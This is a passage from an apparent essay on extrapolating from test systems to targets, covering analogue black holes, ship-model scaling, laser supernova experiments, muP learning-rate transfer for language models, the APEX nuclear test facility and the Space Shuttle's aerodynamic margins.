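Evans and Thébault reply that scientists already draw well-founded conclusions about things they can't reach. They illustrate external validation with the experiments on laser-heated iron, in which physicists measure how well iron conducts heat under the conditions of a planet's core. To apply the result to the Earth, the physicists must assume that iron atoms in the core behave like iron atoms in the laboratory. They can't test a sample of the core, but they have other grounds for the assumption, such as the many past cases in which distant matter behaved like matter nearby. Evans and Thébault use the term "inductive triangulation" for this support from separate kinds of inference.

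Their claim that a strict demand for access would eliminate established science rests on a different example, the nuclear reactions inside stars. Light from these reactions travels only about a centimetre before it interacts with the surrounding gas, so nobody on Earth can see it directly. Physicists instead worked out the reactions by measuring reaction rates in particle accelerators and inferring the lifetimes of stars and the temperatures of their cores from astronomical observations. Most candidate reactions would run too fast or too slowly to match this evidence, or would produce elements in the wrong amounts. The two that remained both turn hydrogen into helium.

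Evans and Thébault also deny that the argument about black holes is damagingly circular. Every inductive argument must assume that its conclusion is possible. For example, no number of black ravens can persuade someone who has seen a white one that all ravens are black. If the objection is only that the argument assumes Hawking radiation has a probability above zero, it applies to all reasoning from evidence.

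This reply succeeds against the general claim that nobody can learn about an inaccessible target. It is less effective for Hawking radiation, because scientists had information from the planets and stars themselves. Seismic waves pass through the Earth's core. The Sun's core emits neutrinos, particles that interact so weakly that most pass straight through the outer layers. The first measurements of solar neutrinos, in 1968, did not match the prediction. The mismatch disappeared only after physicists learned that neutrinos change type on the way and built detectors for the other types. Evans and Thébault themselves credit the neutrinos with putting the theory beyond reasonable doubt.

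Astronomers can observe black holes too, and the orbits of stars near the centre of the Milky Way reveal a very massive one there. But these observations concern its gravity and provide no information about how quantum fields behave at the horizon, which step 2 takes for granted. Evans and Thébault regard the difference between stars and black holes as one of degree. The difference is large, and they accept that there are reasonable grounds for scepticism about the present universality arguments. They add that Hawking radiation would not be beyond reasonable doubt even with stronger arguments and many more experiments.

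Crowther and colleagues go too far in the other direction when they say that the experiments can neither confirm nor disconfirm anything about black holes. One reason to doubt Hawking's calculation was that it used equations outside the range where they hold. If phonons had failed to appear in one fluid after another because the fluid equations failed, that doubt would have grown, so their appearance should reduce it a little. Nappo and Cangiotti reach a similar position by treating the experiments as ordinary arguments from analogy, like those from mice to humans, which they think can provide limited support. They also point out that the analogy is weaker because the experiments show that the effect survives the failure of fluid equations, whereas in a black hole it would have to survive the failure of equations about quantum fields and gravity.

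### What the theory has to supply

An argument of this kind depends on the evidence for the theory which implies that the differences do not matter. Some of that evidence must come from systems other than the stand-in, or the argument is circular. The theory must also hold under the target's conditions. The iron experiments meet both requirements fairly well, because physicists have tested the theory of atoms on many other materials and the experimenters reproduce the core's pressure and temperature.

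The theory behind Hawking radiation is much better supported for laboratory condensates than for black holes. Physicists have a trusted account of how a condensate's atoms behave at short distances, and calculations based on it still predict the radiation where the continuous-fluid equations fail. They have no comparable account of spacetime. Gryb and colleagues examined three families of universality arguments for Hawking radiation and found them all weaker than the ones for phase transitions. The arguments that allow for more kinds of microscopic physics apply to fewer kinds of black hole. The arguments for phase transitions avoid this trade-off because their explanations of why the microscopic physics doesn't matter and why the kind of system doesn't matter are compatible.

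Evans and Thébault recommend further experiments in media whose microscopic physics is less certain. The universality argument is more likely to fail in such a medium, so a success there is stronger evidence about the black hole than another success in a well-understood gas. But no fluid can reproduce the conditions at the Planck length.

A striking resemblance is weaker evidence when no such theory connects the two systems. An oil droplet on a vibrating bath of oil can bounce indefinitely and "walk" across the surface, steered by the waves its bounces make. Experimenters have seen such droplets settle into orbits of fixed sizes, much as quantum particles do, but have had trouble reproducing the reported interference patterns. The behaviour resembles Louis de Broglie's theory from the 1920s, in which a wave guides each particle. Evans and Thébault (2020), in *What can bouncing oil droplets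 tell us about quantum mechanics?*, conclude that the droplets illustrate how quantum particles might work but do not confirm that they work that way. The visible wave on the oil corresponds to a part of de Broglie's theory that nobody can measure, whereas the dumb-hole argument connects something measurable in the gas to something that is, at least in principle, measurable in a black hole.

A company arguing from theory about its large language model would need a theory which implies that the benefit of adding mathematical text does not change with model size. The theory would have to hold at 100 billion parameters and be supported by evidence beyond the company's own small models. When known laws cover both systems, as physicists assume when they scale laboratory experiments to supernovae, researchers can use the equations to work out which quantities the test system has to match.

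## Matching the governing ratios between a scale model and the full-size system

Naval architects can predict a ship's resistance from a 4-metre model, even though the model's resistance and wave heights differ from the ship's, because they know which ratios of physical quantities determine how a hull behaves. These ratios are dimensionless numbers. Their units cancel, so they have the same value in metres as in feet. If a model matches the full-size system in every dimensionless number that governs a result, both will show the same result, scaled up or down.

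The word "prototype" can be confusing. Fluid mechanics textbooks use it for the full-size target, even when nobody has built it yet. In manufacturing it usually has its everyday sense, and *Online functional testing with rapid prototypes* (Cho, Wood and Crawford, 1998) uses it for the test piece.

### Dimensionless numbers and the pi theorem

Measuring one pendulum is enough to predict the period of a pendulum of any length. Suppose that, for a given angle of release, the period T depends only on the pendulum's length l, its mass m and the strength of gravity g. The only combination of these whose units cancel is T√(g/l), or a power of it. Mass does not appear because no other quantity has a unit of mass to cancel it. T√(g/l) must therefore have the same value for every pendulum released at that angle. If a 1-metre pendulum takes 2 seconds to swing back and forth, a 25-metre one will take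 10.

In 1914 the American physicist Edgar Buckingham published the general rule, which became known as the pi theorem because he used the Greek letter pi for each dimensionless number. If a law relates n quantities that can all be expressed in k independent units, such as the metre, the kilogram and the second, it is equivalent to a relation between n − k dimensionless numbers. The pendulum has four quantities and three units, which leaves one dimensionless number.

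The resistance R of a ship's hull of a given shape depends on its length L, its speed V, the density ρ and viscosity μ of the water, and gravity g. Six quantities and three units leave three numbers, which naval architects usually write as

Fr = V/√(gL),  Re = VL/ν,  C_T = R/(½ρSV²).

Here ν is the viscosity divided by the density, and S is the area of hull in contact with the water. The Froude number, Fr, measures inertia relative to gravity and governs the waves the hull makes. The Reynolds number, Re, measures inertia relative to viscosity and governs friction and the onset of turbulence. C_T is the coefficient of total resistance.

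According to the theorem, Fr and Re together determine C_T for a given hull shape. If the model and the ship have the same shape, Fr and Re, they also have the same C_T. The engineer can then calculate the ship's resistance from the model's C_T and the ship's size and speed, without knowing the formula that relates C_T to Fr and Re.

Engineers cannot use the theorem to check whether their list of quantities is complete. Surface tension affects the ripples around a very small ship model, for example, so it adds a fourth number to match. Engineers need to know beforehand which quantities matter, even if they copy the target more exactly. *Models of machines and models of phenomena* gives the example of a full-size replica of the Wright brothers' aeroplane, whose builders spent years copying the structure, engine and materials. On 17 December 2003, exactly a century after the first flight and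 at the same place, the replica failed to leave the ground because there was too little wind. The organisers pointed out that it had reproduced the brothers' attempt of May 1904, which failed for the same reason.

### Why a ship model cannot match both numbers

To match the ship's Froude number, a model must travel more slowly than the ship, at a speed proportional to the square root of its length. Suppose the ship will be 100 metres long and travel at 10 metres per second. A 1:25 model is 4 metres long and must travel at 2 metres per second. Both then have a Froude number of about 0.32 and make waves of the same shape.

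If water's kinematic viscosity ν is about one millionth of a square metre per second, the Reynolds number is about 1 billion for the ship and 8 million for the model. To match the ship's Reynolds number in water, the model would have to travel at 250 metres per second, and its Froude number would then be far too high. Matching both numbers would require a liquid with 1/125 of water's kinematic viscosity, and no liquid suitable for a towing tank comes close. Cho and colleagues call a model distorted if any of its dimensionless numbers differs from the target's, so every ship model in water is distorted by their definition.

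The English engineer William Froude, who towed model hulls through a tank in the 1870s, began with a rule that ignored viscosity. As Sterrett describes it, a ship n times as long as the model, moving at √n times the model's speed, meets n³ times the resistance, which is 15,625 times for a 1:25 model. But Froude noticed that his smaller models met disproportionately high resistance, and suspected viscosity was the reason.

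### Froude's method

Froude's solution was to divide the resistance into two parts and scale each separately:

C_T = C_F + C_R.

C_F is the coefficient of friction, which he assumed to depend on viscosity in the same way as the friction on a flat plank, which he measured by towing planks. C_R is the remainder, mostly wave-making resistance, and he assumed it was the same for model and ship at equal Froude numbers.

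Naval architects still use the method, with a newer formula for friction. In 1957 the International Towing Tank Conference (ITTC), an association of organisations that test ship models, adopted the line

C_F = 0.075/(log₁₀ Re − 2)².

For the model, log₁₀ Re is about 6.9, so C_F is about 0.0031. For the ship, log₁₀ Re is 9, so C_F is 0.075/49, or about 0.0015. Suppose the towing test gives the model a total coefficient of 0.0045. Subtracting the model's friction leaves 0.0014, and adding the ship's friction gives the ship a total coefficient of 0.0029.

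| | Model | Ship |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 m | 100 m |
| Speed | 2 m/s | 10 m/s |
| Froude number | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Reynolds number | 8 million | 1 billion |
| Friction coefficient (from the formula) | 0.0031 | 0.0015 |
| Remainder | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |
| Total coefficient | 0.0045 (measured) | 0.0029 (predicted) |

Without the division, the engineer would have used 0.0045 for the ship and overestimated its resistance by about 55 per cent. Naval architects then add a roughness allowance, because the paint and welds of a real hull create more friction than a smooth surface.

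About half of the ship's predicted resistance comes from the friction formula and the rest from the model test. The second half also depends on the formula, because the engineer finds this remainder by subtracting the calculated friction from the model's measured resistance. If the model's true friction coefficient were 0.0028, the remainder would be 0.0017 and the ship's predicted resistance would rise by about 10 per cent.

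Dividing a hull's drag into friction and a remainder assumes that friction and wave-making don't affect each other and that a curved hull has the same friction as a flat plank. It also assumes that the remainder doesn't depend on viscosity, although it includes drag from eddies behind the stern, which does. A single towing test cannot check these assumptions because it measures only the total drag. Engineers can tow models of several sizes and see whether the remainder stays the same, but this checks the division only up to the size of the largest model.

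Froude checked this on a real ship, HMS Greyhound, which the Royal Navy let him use in 1871. HMS Active towed the Greyhound at a range of speeds, using a rope run from a boom on the Active's side to keep the Greyhound out of its wake, and an instrument measured the pull on the rope. Froude compared the results with those from a model of the Greyhound and reported them to the Institution of Naval Architects in 1874. They agreed closely once he allowed for the ship's copper-covered bottom being rougher than the model, so the agreement depended partly on the size of that allowance. The Greyhound was also a substitute for the ships whose resistance Froude wanted to predict, which did not yet exist. Builders have since measured the performance of many new ships at sea, so naval architects can compare their predictions with a long record of results and adjust their allowances.

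Cho and colleagues propose a similar correction for machine parts. A designer may have a nylon copy of a part that the factory will make in aluminium, which deforms differently. The designer also makes a simple shape, such as a plain rod, in both materials and measures how their deformations are related. Applying that relation to the more complicated nylon part predicts how the aluminium one will deform. Cho and colleagues report that this worked better than ordinary scaling in a computer simulation and in an experiment. Like Froude, who applied the friction of planks to hulls, they assume that a correction measured on a simple shape also holds for a complicated one. Engineers who build small test versions of nuclear reactors also accept some distortions and calculate their size.

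### Laser experiments and supernovae

Physicists have tried to use the same kind of reasoning to learn about exploding stars from pieces of plastic and foam. Ryutov and colleagues argued in 1999 that a laboratory fluid and a supernova will behave in the same way, despite the enormous difference in size, if they meet certain conditions. The effects of viscosity, heat conduction, energy loss by radiation and magnetic fields must be negligible in both. Energy per unit volume must be proportional to pressure. The two systems must also start with the same geometry and have the same Euler number, which compares pressure forces with inertial forces.

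In 2018, Kuranz and colleagues published experiments on the Rayleigh–Taylor instability from the National Ignition Facility in California, which can focus 192 laser beams on a target about the size of a pencil eraser. The instability develops where a lighter fluid pushes into a denser one, and fingers of fluid with mushroom-shaped caps form at the boundary. Astrophysicists expect these fingers in a young supernova remnant, where the dense material thrown off by the star meets the thin gas around it.

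The lasers heated a small cavity until it gave off X-rays, which sent a blast wave through dense plastic into lighter foam. The researchers compared versions with high and low flows of energy across the boundary. In the high-flow version, the fingers had no caps and the mixed region was shorter. In the supernova SN 1993J, the flow of heat was larger relative to the other energies than in the laboratory, so the researchers concluded that it probably had a larger effect there. They said that models of young remnants must take it into account.

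Boyd (2023), in *Laboratory Astrophysics*, argues that the experiment did not meet the conditions for this inference. Its purpose was to study the effect of a large flow of heat, but Ryutov's conditions require that flow to be negligible. The researchers estimated that heat conduction in the supernova carried about 1,000 times as much energy into the denser layer as mechanical motion did. The Euler numbers also differed, at about 4 for the supernova and 5 for the laboratory. The researchers noted that the assumptions behind these estimates could vary by a factor of ten or more, which makes the difference less damaging but also means that they had not shown the numbers to be equal.

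Kuranz and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They wrote that they meant only to show that energy flows are important in young remnants, not to scale their results to one particular supernova. Even a conclusion about the direction of an effect needs some reason to think that a much larger heat flow would strengthen that effect rather than set off a different process. According to Boyd, the similarity argument was supposed to supply that reason and could not. She adds that physicists could have used Ryutov's conditions and observations of SN 1993J, without the experiment, to reach the more modest conclusion that ordinary fluid models may fail in such remnants.

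For the ship, engineers know which number does not match and can correct the error with a separately tested formula, but Kuranz and colleagues had no such formula for heat flow.

### Scaling the learning rate of a neural network

AI developers face a similar problem when they choose the hyperparameters, or settings, for a large training run. One of the most important is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. The model learns slowly if the rate is too low, and training can become unstable and fail if it is too high. Developers can try hundreds of learning rates on a small model but not on a very large one.

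The best learning rate for a small model is usually wrong for a large one. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) demonstrated this with a simple image-recognition network. As the network's width, the number of values each layer passes to the next, increased from 256 to 8,192, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten. The paper proposed maximal update parametrization (muP), in which developers rescale each layer's initial parameters and learning rate according to that layer's width, so that the best value of a single overall learning rate stays about the same.

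muP works by holding a ratio constant. A layer multiplies its inputs by parameters called weights and adds up the results. Let W be the layer's weights, Y its outputs, and ΔW and ΔY the changes in them after one training step. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, write the relative change in the outputs as

‖ΔY‖/‖Y‖ = A × ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖,

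where ‖ ‖ is the overall size of a set of numbers. A, the alignment ratio, measures how much more closely the inputs line up with the change in the weights than with the weights themselves. At first the weights are random, so many of the terms in a layer's sum cancel out. But training calculates the change in the weights from the inputs, so the terms it adds tend to reinforce one another. The wider the layer, the greater the difference, and muP assumes that A grows with the square root of the width.

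Making a network 16 times as wide makes A 4 times as large. With Adam, a common training algorithm, the relative change in the weights also becomes 4 times as large if the learning rate stays the same, so each step would change the layer's outputs 16 times as much. To prevent this, muP divides that layer's learning rate by 16.

Other layers need different rules. The embedding layer, which turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, looks the list up instead of adding across the width, so its learning rate stays the same as the network gets wider. A single correction to the whole network would needlessly slow the embedding layer's learning.

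Like the Froude and Reynolds numbers, the ratio ‖ΔY‖/‖Y‖ is dimensionless, but matching it guarantees less. The laws of fluid motion imply that two hulls with the same shape and the same values of both numbers have the same resistance coefficient, whereas no comparable law implies that two networks with the same ratio have the same best learning rate. Kosson and colleagues call this step "a heuristic without guarantees".

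### The first transfers from small models to large ones

*Tensor Programs V* tested muP on language models that were large at the time. In one experiment, the researchers tried 256 combinations of settings on a model with 13 million parameters and used the best one to train BERT-large, which has 350 million. Its test loss was 1.683, compared with 1.731 using the published settings. Training failed when they copied settings from the small model without muP. The search used about as much computation as training BERT-large once.

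In the largest experiment, a model with about 40 million parameters supplied the settings for a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. Searching for those settings used 7 per cent as much computation as the full training run. The final model reached a loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a new run with the original settings, and performed about as well overall as a GPT-3 model twice its size.

The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was not entirely fair. They trained the muP model with more precise arithmetic because it had kept failing at the lower precision. They also later discovered that the comparison model used a different form of attention, the mechanism that relates pieces of text to one another. These differences may account for some of the improvement, but the experiment still shows that settings from a model 168 times smaller could produce a good large model.

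For this kind of transfer to work, the small model's best learning rate must be similar to the large model's, but its performance need not be. *Tensor Programs V* calls it a theoretical puzzle that the best settings stop changing at a modest width while the loss keeps improving. It also lists settings that should not transfer, such as those that prevent a model from memorising its training data, because their best values depend on the amount of data as well as model size.

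### Newer tests of muP

Later research has partly explained why muP works. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) proves that the best learning rate approaches a constant above zero as width grows, but only for linear networks, which are much simpler than language models.

The explanation for language models seems to differ from the original one. Kosson and colleagues measured the alignment ratio while training models based on Meta's LLaMA design. The ratio was initially higher in wider networks, as muP assumes, but soon fell to about 1 regardless of width. One reason is that the theory suits training steps that use few tokens relative to the network's width. Their steps each used about a million tokens, while their layers were at most 6,144 wide.

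Once A is about 1 at every width, wide and narrow networks need the same relative change in their weights, and muP's reduction of the learning rate becomes a mistake. In these experiments, the mistake was corrected by weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Later in training, the relative change in the weights depends on the learning rate multiplied by the weight decay, so dividing the first by 16 and multiplying the second by 16 leaves the relative change the same. The best learning rate transferred well with this adjustment and poorly without it. Kosson and colleagues conclude that muP's main practical benefit is to make the first steps of training smaller. In some of their experiments, a slower start to training worked about as well.

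Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, reach a different conclusion. They tested all 16 combinations of the four changes that separate muP from their standard method, and found that nearly all the benefit came from the higher learning rate of the embedding layer. The two results are compatible because Kalra and Barkeshli's standard method already included the adjustments that Kosson and colleagues were studying, which reduce the learning rate of the middle layers as width increases and change weight decay to match.

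Both results suggest that muP produced good learning rates partly for reasons that its theory does not include. Developers therefore have less reason to expect it to keep working on much larger models, where nobody has tested it. *Tensor Programs V* claimed that a small model of fixed size could supply the settings for a target of any size. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) gives a counterexample, a two-layer network on an artificial task. Even with muP, the best setting at widths up to 8,192 was clearly not the best for wider networks.

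Large models also usually train on more text than small ones, and *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) points out that muP does not directly cover this change. *Tensor Programs V* had reported, based only on experiments, that settings also transferred across training time and batch size, the amount of data used in each step. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues found in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) that the best learning rate changed with both unless they added further rules. For example, their rule doubles the learning rate when the batch size quadruples.

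With these rules, Mlodozeniec and colleagues carried settings from a model of 50 million parameters directly to a training run with about 600 times the compute. They also tuned separate settings for different parts of the network. At the small size, a model without these separate settings needed 2.3 times as much training to perform equally well. The separate settings still helped at the large size, but they made training only 1.32 times as fast.

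Researchers disagree about how much a slightly wrong learning rate matters in a large model. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried random settings on models of several sizes. The share that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9 per cent at 4 million parameters to 28.1 per cent at 134 million. On this evidence, larger models tolerate a wider range of settings, which may be another reason why transferred settings work. But *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), which used a different training algorithm, found that even a modest learning-rate mismatch wasted a lot of compute at large scale. Both findings may be right, because a large model's loss falls slowly as compute increases. With better settings, a model within 0.1 bits of the best loss could still have reached the same loss using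 much less compute.

The sensitivity of small models also makes it harder for developers to compare designs. If they tune one design more carefully than another, it may do better in small tests even though the other would be better at full size. Lourie and colleagues faced this problem when comparing two positions for the layers that keep a network's internal values in a stable range. One design was much harder to tune, so they tried about 500 combinations of settings for it at each of the two smaller sizes, compared with 128 for the other.

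The company with the 1-billion-parameter model could use muP to choose the learning rate for its 100-billion-parameter model. It would need additional rules if the large model also trained on more text. But muP would not help it decide whether to buy the mathematical text. Nobody has found a ratio that the company could match between the two models to make the text equally useful to both.

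## Listing design differences and allowing for those that were missed

Engineers cannot use a full-size nuclear plant to stage the accidents they most want to understand. In a loss-of-coolant accident, for example, a pipe breaks and water escapes from the reactor. If water no longer covers the fuel, the fuel can melt, because radioactive decay keeps heating it after the chain reaction stops. Engineers therefore test a smaller facility, but a reactor has far more ratios that govern its behavior than a ship's hull does, and they cannot match them all. They list the ways the facility differs from the plant and calculate the size of the important differences. They also need a margin for differences they misjudged or missed.

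### Ranking the phenomena that matter

The list is usually a phenomena identification and ranking table. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its contractors developed these tables in the late 1980s, when the commission began to accept realistic accident calculations with stated uncertainties as an alternative to deliberately pessimistic ones.

A panel of experts first chooses one plant, one accident and one measure of harm, such as the peak temperature of the metal around the fuel. The panel divides the accident into phases, because a process that dominates the first minute may hardly matter an hour later. For each phase, the experts list the physical processes, such as boiling in the core or flow through the break, and rank each one's effect on the chosen measure as high, medium or low. Many panels also rank how well researchers understand each process. Important but poorly understood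 processes need experiments most.

Engineers then give each important process a dimensionless number. In a method that Novak Zuber published in 1991, called hierarchical two-tiered scaling, the number is

Π = ωτ,

where ω is the rate at which the process changes some quantity, such as the heat stored in the water, and τ is the time the water spends in that part of the system. If the walls remove 0.01 per cent of the heat each second and the water stays for 100 seconds, Π is 0.01. The mismatch between the facility and the plant is the distortion,

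D = (Π_target − Π_stand-in)/Π_target.

A distortion of zero means that the process in the facility perfectly matches the process in the plant. At 0.5, the process is half as strong in the facility as in the plant, and a negative value means that it is stronger in the facility than in the plant.

### The APEX facility

The Advanced Plant Experiment (APEX) at Oregon State University is a small model of the AP600, a 600-megawatt reactor designed by Westinghouse. The AP600's safety systems are passive, meaning they move cooling water mainly by gravity and natural circulation instead of pumps. *Scaling analysis for the OSU AP600 test facility (APEX)* (Reyes and Hochreiter, 1998) describes the analysis behind APEX as the first and most comprehensive application of Zuber's method.

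APEX is a quarter of the plant's height and has 1/192 of its volume. Other scale factors follow from these two.

| Quantity | APEX relative to the AP600 |
|---|---|
| Height | 1/4 |
| Volume | 1/192 |
| Cross-sectional area | 1/48 |
| Speed of water driven by gravity | 1/2 |
| Time | 1/2 |
| Volume of water flowing per second | 1/96 |

Water that falls a quarter of the distance reaches half the speed, so the fall takes half the time. An event that takes two hours in the plant should therefore take one hour in APEX. The designers gave up the plant's exact shape to get these proportions. APEX has 1/48 of the plant's area, so it is about 1/7 as wide, which makes it tall and thin compared with the plant.

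APEX also uses electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel. According to *APEX Test Facility Description*, the facility's main components can run for long periods at 2,760 kilopascals, about 27 times atmospheric pressure. A plant of this type normally operates at more than five times that pressure, so APEX cannot reproduce the start of an accident under the plant's actual conditions.

### Working out one distortion

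Heat loss through the walls is a difference that any small vessel has. A vessel built at one-tenth scale in every direction has 1/100 of the surface and 1/1,000 of the volume, which gives it ten times as much surface for each litre of water. Suppose the plant's vessel would lose 1 per cent of its stored heat through the walls during an accident. If the small vessel loses heat equally fast per square metre for the same length of time, it loses 10 per cent, and the distortion is

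D = (0.01 − 0.10)/0.01 = −9.

However, events driven by gravity would run about 3.2 times as fast in the small vessel, because time scales with the square root of height. The vessel would then lose about 3.2 per cent of its heat, which is a distortion of about −2.2. The same calculation for APEX gives about seven times the plant's side wall area per litre, with events taking half as long, so the relative heat loss would be about 3.5 times the plant's if nobody corrected it.

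Extra heat loss from the test vessel cools the water and condenses steam, which can make the design appear safer than it is. To compensate, experimenters can insulate the vessel, warm its walls from outside or turn up the heaters. They can also accept the heat loss and account for it in their calculations.

The importance of a distortion depends on more than its size. If the plant would lose 0.001 per cent of its heat through the walls and the facility loses 0.01 per cent, the distortion is again −9, but both losses are negligible. A distortion of 0.3 in the flow of emergency water could be much more serious. Engineers need the panel's ranking to decide which distortions to reduce, so an error in the ranking can leave a serious distortion uncorrected.

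A test facility may also represent one phase of an accident well and the next poorly. Wulff and Rohatgi (1998) therefore divided an accident into five main phases when they assessed three existing facilities, including APEX. The accident was a one-inch break in one of the AP600's cold legs, the pipes that return cooled water to the reactor.

The company planning a 100-billion-parameter language model could list and rank the differences between its two models in the same way, but it has no equations for calculating their distortions.

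### Checking a computer code at several sizes

Engineers use a computer code to extrapolate from the facility's results to the plant. The code divides the reactor into many small volumes and calculates how water, steam and heat move between them. Its basic equations come from physics, but it also needs formulas fitted to experiments, such as those for the friction between steam and water. The engineers first enter the facility's dimensions and compare the code's results with the test, then enter the plant's dimensions.

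A code's agreement with one test facility is weak evidence that it will work for the plant, because two errors may cancel at one size but not at another. Engineers therefore run counterpart tests, which simulate the same accident in facilities of different sizes. *Comparative Study of Station Blackout Counterpart Tests in APEX and ROSA/AP600* compares APEX with a Japanese facility that has the plant's full height and pressure. In a simulated loss of electrical power, the two facilities agreed reasonably well on when the pressure fell and how fast the water drained. The study concludes that APEX reproduces the sequence of events despite its reduced height and pressure.

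Both facilities hold much less water than the plant and use electric heaters. An error caused by either feature could affect both facilities and would not show up in the comparison.

APEX tests were a critical part of the AP600's design certification process, completed in 1999, according to *Evaluation of the Scaling of the APEX-1000 Test Facility to AP1000*. No utility ever built an AP600. The university modified APEX to represent its larger successor, the AP1000, which relies heavily on the AP600 design. AP1000 plants now run in China and the United States, but their normal operation does not test the predictions about accidents.

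### The first Space Shuttle flight

NASA could compare its predictions for the Space Shuttle with a real flight only by flying it with two astronauts on board. Test pilots normally take a new aircraft to higher speeds in small steps, but a Shuttle returning from orbit had to pass through the whole range of speeds, from about 27 times the speed of sound down to landing. By the first orbital flight, in April 1981, engineers had built 101 models and tested them in wind tunnels for about 46,000 hours, according to Young, Underwood and colleagues in *The Aerodynamic Challenges of the Design and Development of the Space Shuttle*.

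Most of the predictions were good. The main exceptions came early in the descent, and one was in trim, the balance of forces that holds the nose at a steady angle. The Shuttle descended with its nose raised about 40 degrees from its direction of travel. It held that angle partly with the body flap, a hinged panel at the rear that pushes the tail up and the nose down when lowered. On the first flight, the flap had to be lowered to about 16 degrees. Brauckmann, Paulson and Weilmuenster (1995), in *Experimental and Computational Analysis of Shuttle Orbiter Hypersonic Trim Anomaly*, state that this was twice the angle engineers had thought necessary, which implies a prediction of about 8 degrees.

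The lift on the Shuttle effectively acted further forward than predicted, by up to 0.7 per cent of the vehicle's reference length. That is only about 23 centimetres, but its centre of gravity could vary by just 2.5 per cent of the same length.

The cause was the heat of the air behind the Shuttle's shock wave. At very high speed, this air becomes so hot that its molecules break apart, which lowers the ratio of specific heats, γ. This ratio governs how the pressure of a gas changes as it expands. Brauckmann and colleagues calculated that γ fell from 1.4 in undisturbed air to about 1.14 near the Shuttle's surface. As a result, the pressure holding up the rear of the vehicle was lower than in the wind tunnels, where the air stayed much cooler, and the nose rose.

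Brauckmann and colleagues later tested models in two other gases. A helium tunnel closely matched the flight's Mach number (speed divided by the speed of sound) and Reynolds number, but helium's γ is 1.667, and the model's nose pitched down compared with the real flight. A tunnel using carbon tetrafluoride, a heavy gas, reproduced almost the whole error. It ran at only Mach 6, compared with about Mach 24 in flight, but γ near the model was about 1.15. For this result, γ mattered more than the Mach and Reynolds numbers, which engineers usually try to match. Computer calculations that included the chemistry of hot air also did well. *Navier-Stokes simulations of Orbiter aerodynamic characteristics including pitch trim and bodyflap* (1994) reports flap angles within 10 per cent of those in flight.

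The engineers had included hot air in their list of differences. They studied its effect in 1974 but did not trust the results, because the computer codes of the time could not represent the Shuttle's shape well enough. They left the prediction unchanged and widened the margin on the nose-up side by an estimate of the effect. The trim error was in that direction, but Young and colleagues report that above Mach 10 it was still well outside the margin.

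### How NASA set and used the margins

NASA used two sets of margins. The smaller, called tolerances, came from repeating wind-tunnel tests with different models, tunnels and teams. The larger, called variations, were meant to cover the greatest errors that might reasonably occur in flight. A team of specialists estimated the variations by comparing wind-tunnel predictions with flight results for earlier aircraft of similar shape.

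The earlier flights provided data for this comparison only below Mach 3. At higher speeds, the team usually multiplied the tolerances by 1.5 and made the separate addition for hot air. Repeated tests can show how much results differ between wind tunnels, but they cannot reveal an error that all the tunnels share. Every tunnel that used cool air had the same error in trim, so a margin based on the differences between tunnels gave little protection against it. Dividing the monkeys' dose of TGN1412 by 500 had a similar weakness, because it allowed for a difference in sensitivity, but the species differed in which cells could respond.

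The margins were still useful. Gamble, Cooke and colleagues, in *The Development and Application of Aerodynamic Uncertainties*, describe how engineers simulated descents with deliberately wrong predictions. Nine quantities governed the Shuttle's sideways motion, and setting each to either end of its margin gave 512 combinations, too many to study closely. The engineers chose 26 difficult ones and had pilots fly almost 600 simulated runs. In one combination, firing a single steering jet turned the Shuttle the wrong way, so the engineers changed the control system to fire at least two at a time.

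A case that failed with the smaller margins required a design change. If a case failed only with the larger margins, a review board decided whether to change the design or accept the risk. The engineers also used the larger margins to choose the centre of gravity for the first flight, which they set at 66.7 per cent of the body length.

When the real trim differed from the prediction, the control system corrected it without anyone having to know the cause. It moved the body flap, which had enough travel, until the other control surfaces returned to their planned positions. Spare control of this kind can protect against errors that nobody listed, if those errors affect something the controls can change. The error exceeded the trim margin, so the safe landing does not show that the margin was large enough.

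### Problems missing from the list

Engineers can also know about a physical effect and fail to notice that it applies to their design. The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that the United States flew in the 1960s at up to 6.7 times the speed of sound. On one flight it carried a dummy engine on a pylon under the tail. Shock waves from the dummy engine struck the pylon and melted part of it. *A Comparison of Hypersonic Vehicle Flight and Prediction Results* (Iliff and Shafer, 1995) reports that the heating there was about nine times the undisturbed level. Earlier general studies had found that shock waves could increase heating by five to ten times, but the engineers had not expected this to happen at the pylon.

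Hugh Dryden, a senior American aeronautical scientist, said in 1956 that the X-15 would help "to make known the overlooked and the unexpected problems". Some unexpected effects came from attempts to solve something else. The X-15's designers put slots in the front edge of the wing so that the metal could expand as it warmed. The slots made the air behind them turbulent, which more than doubled the heating. The wind-tunnel model had a rough strip to make the airflow turbulent, as it was expected to be in flight. The strip also increased the heating, and the tunnel results at low angles were 50 to 100 per cent higher than those from the real aircraft.

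The Shuttle's engineers discovered one omission by chance. In January 1980, researchers at NASA's Langley centre were testing a model for another purpose when they found that its sideways stability at Mach 6 differed greatly from the official prediction. Earlier tests had turned the model sideways in steps of one or two degrees, but in some conditions its behaviour changed after only half a degree. Simulations showed that this difference, combined with wind and other errors, could make the Shuttle lose control as it rolled from one side to the other. NASA changed the route of the first flight to avoid that manoeuvre near Mach 6.

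Another error went unnoticed until the flight. During the first rolling manoeuvre, the Shuttle swung up to 4 degrees sideways, where simulations had predicted 1 degree. The engineers had overestimated how much the side-firing jets would roll the Shuttle by disturbing the air around it. They had scaled the wind-tunnel results for these jets by the ratio of the jets' gas flow to the surrounding airflow, because that ratio fitted the data best. Young and colleagues cite a later analysis that concluded the right ratio was still unknown.

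### When a measured error applies to a new case

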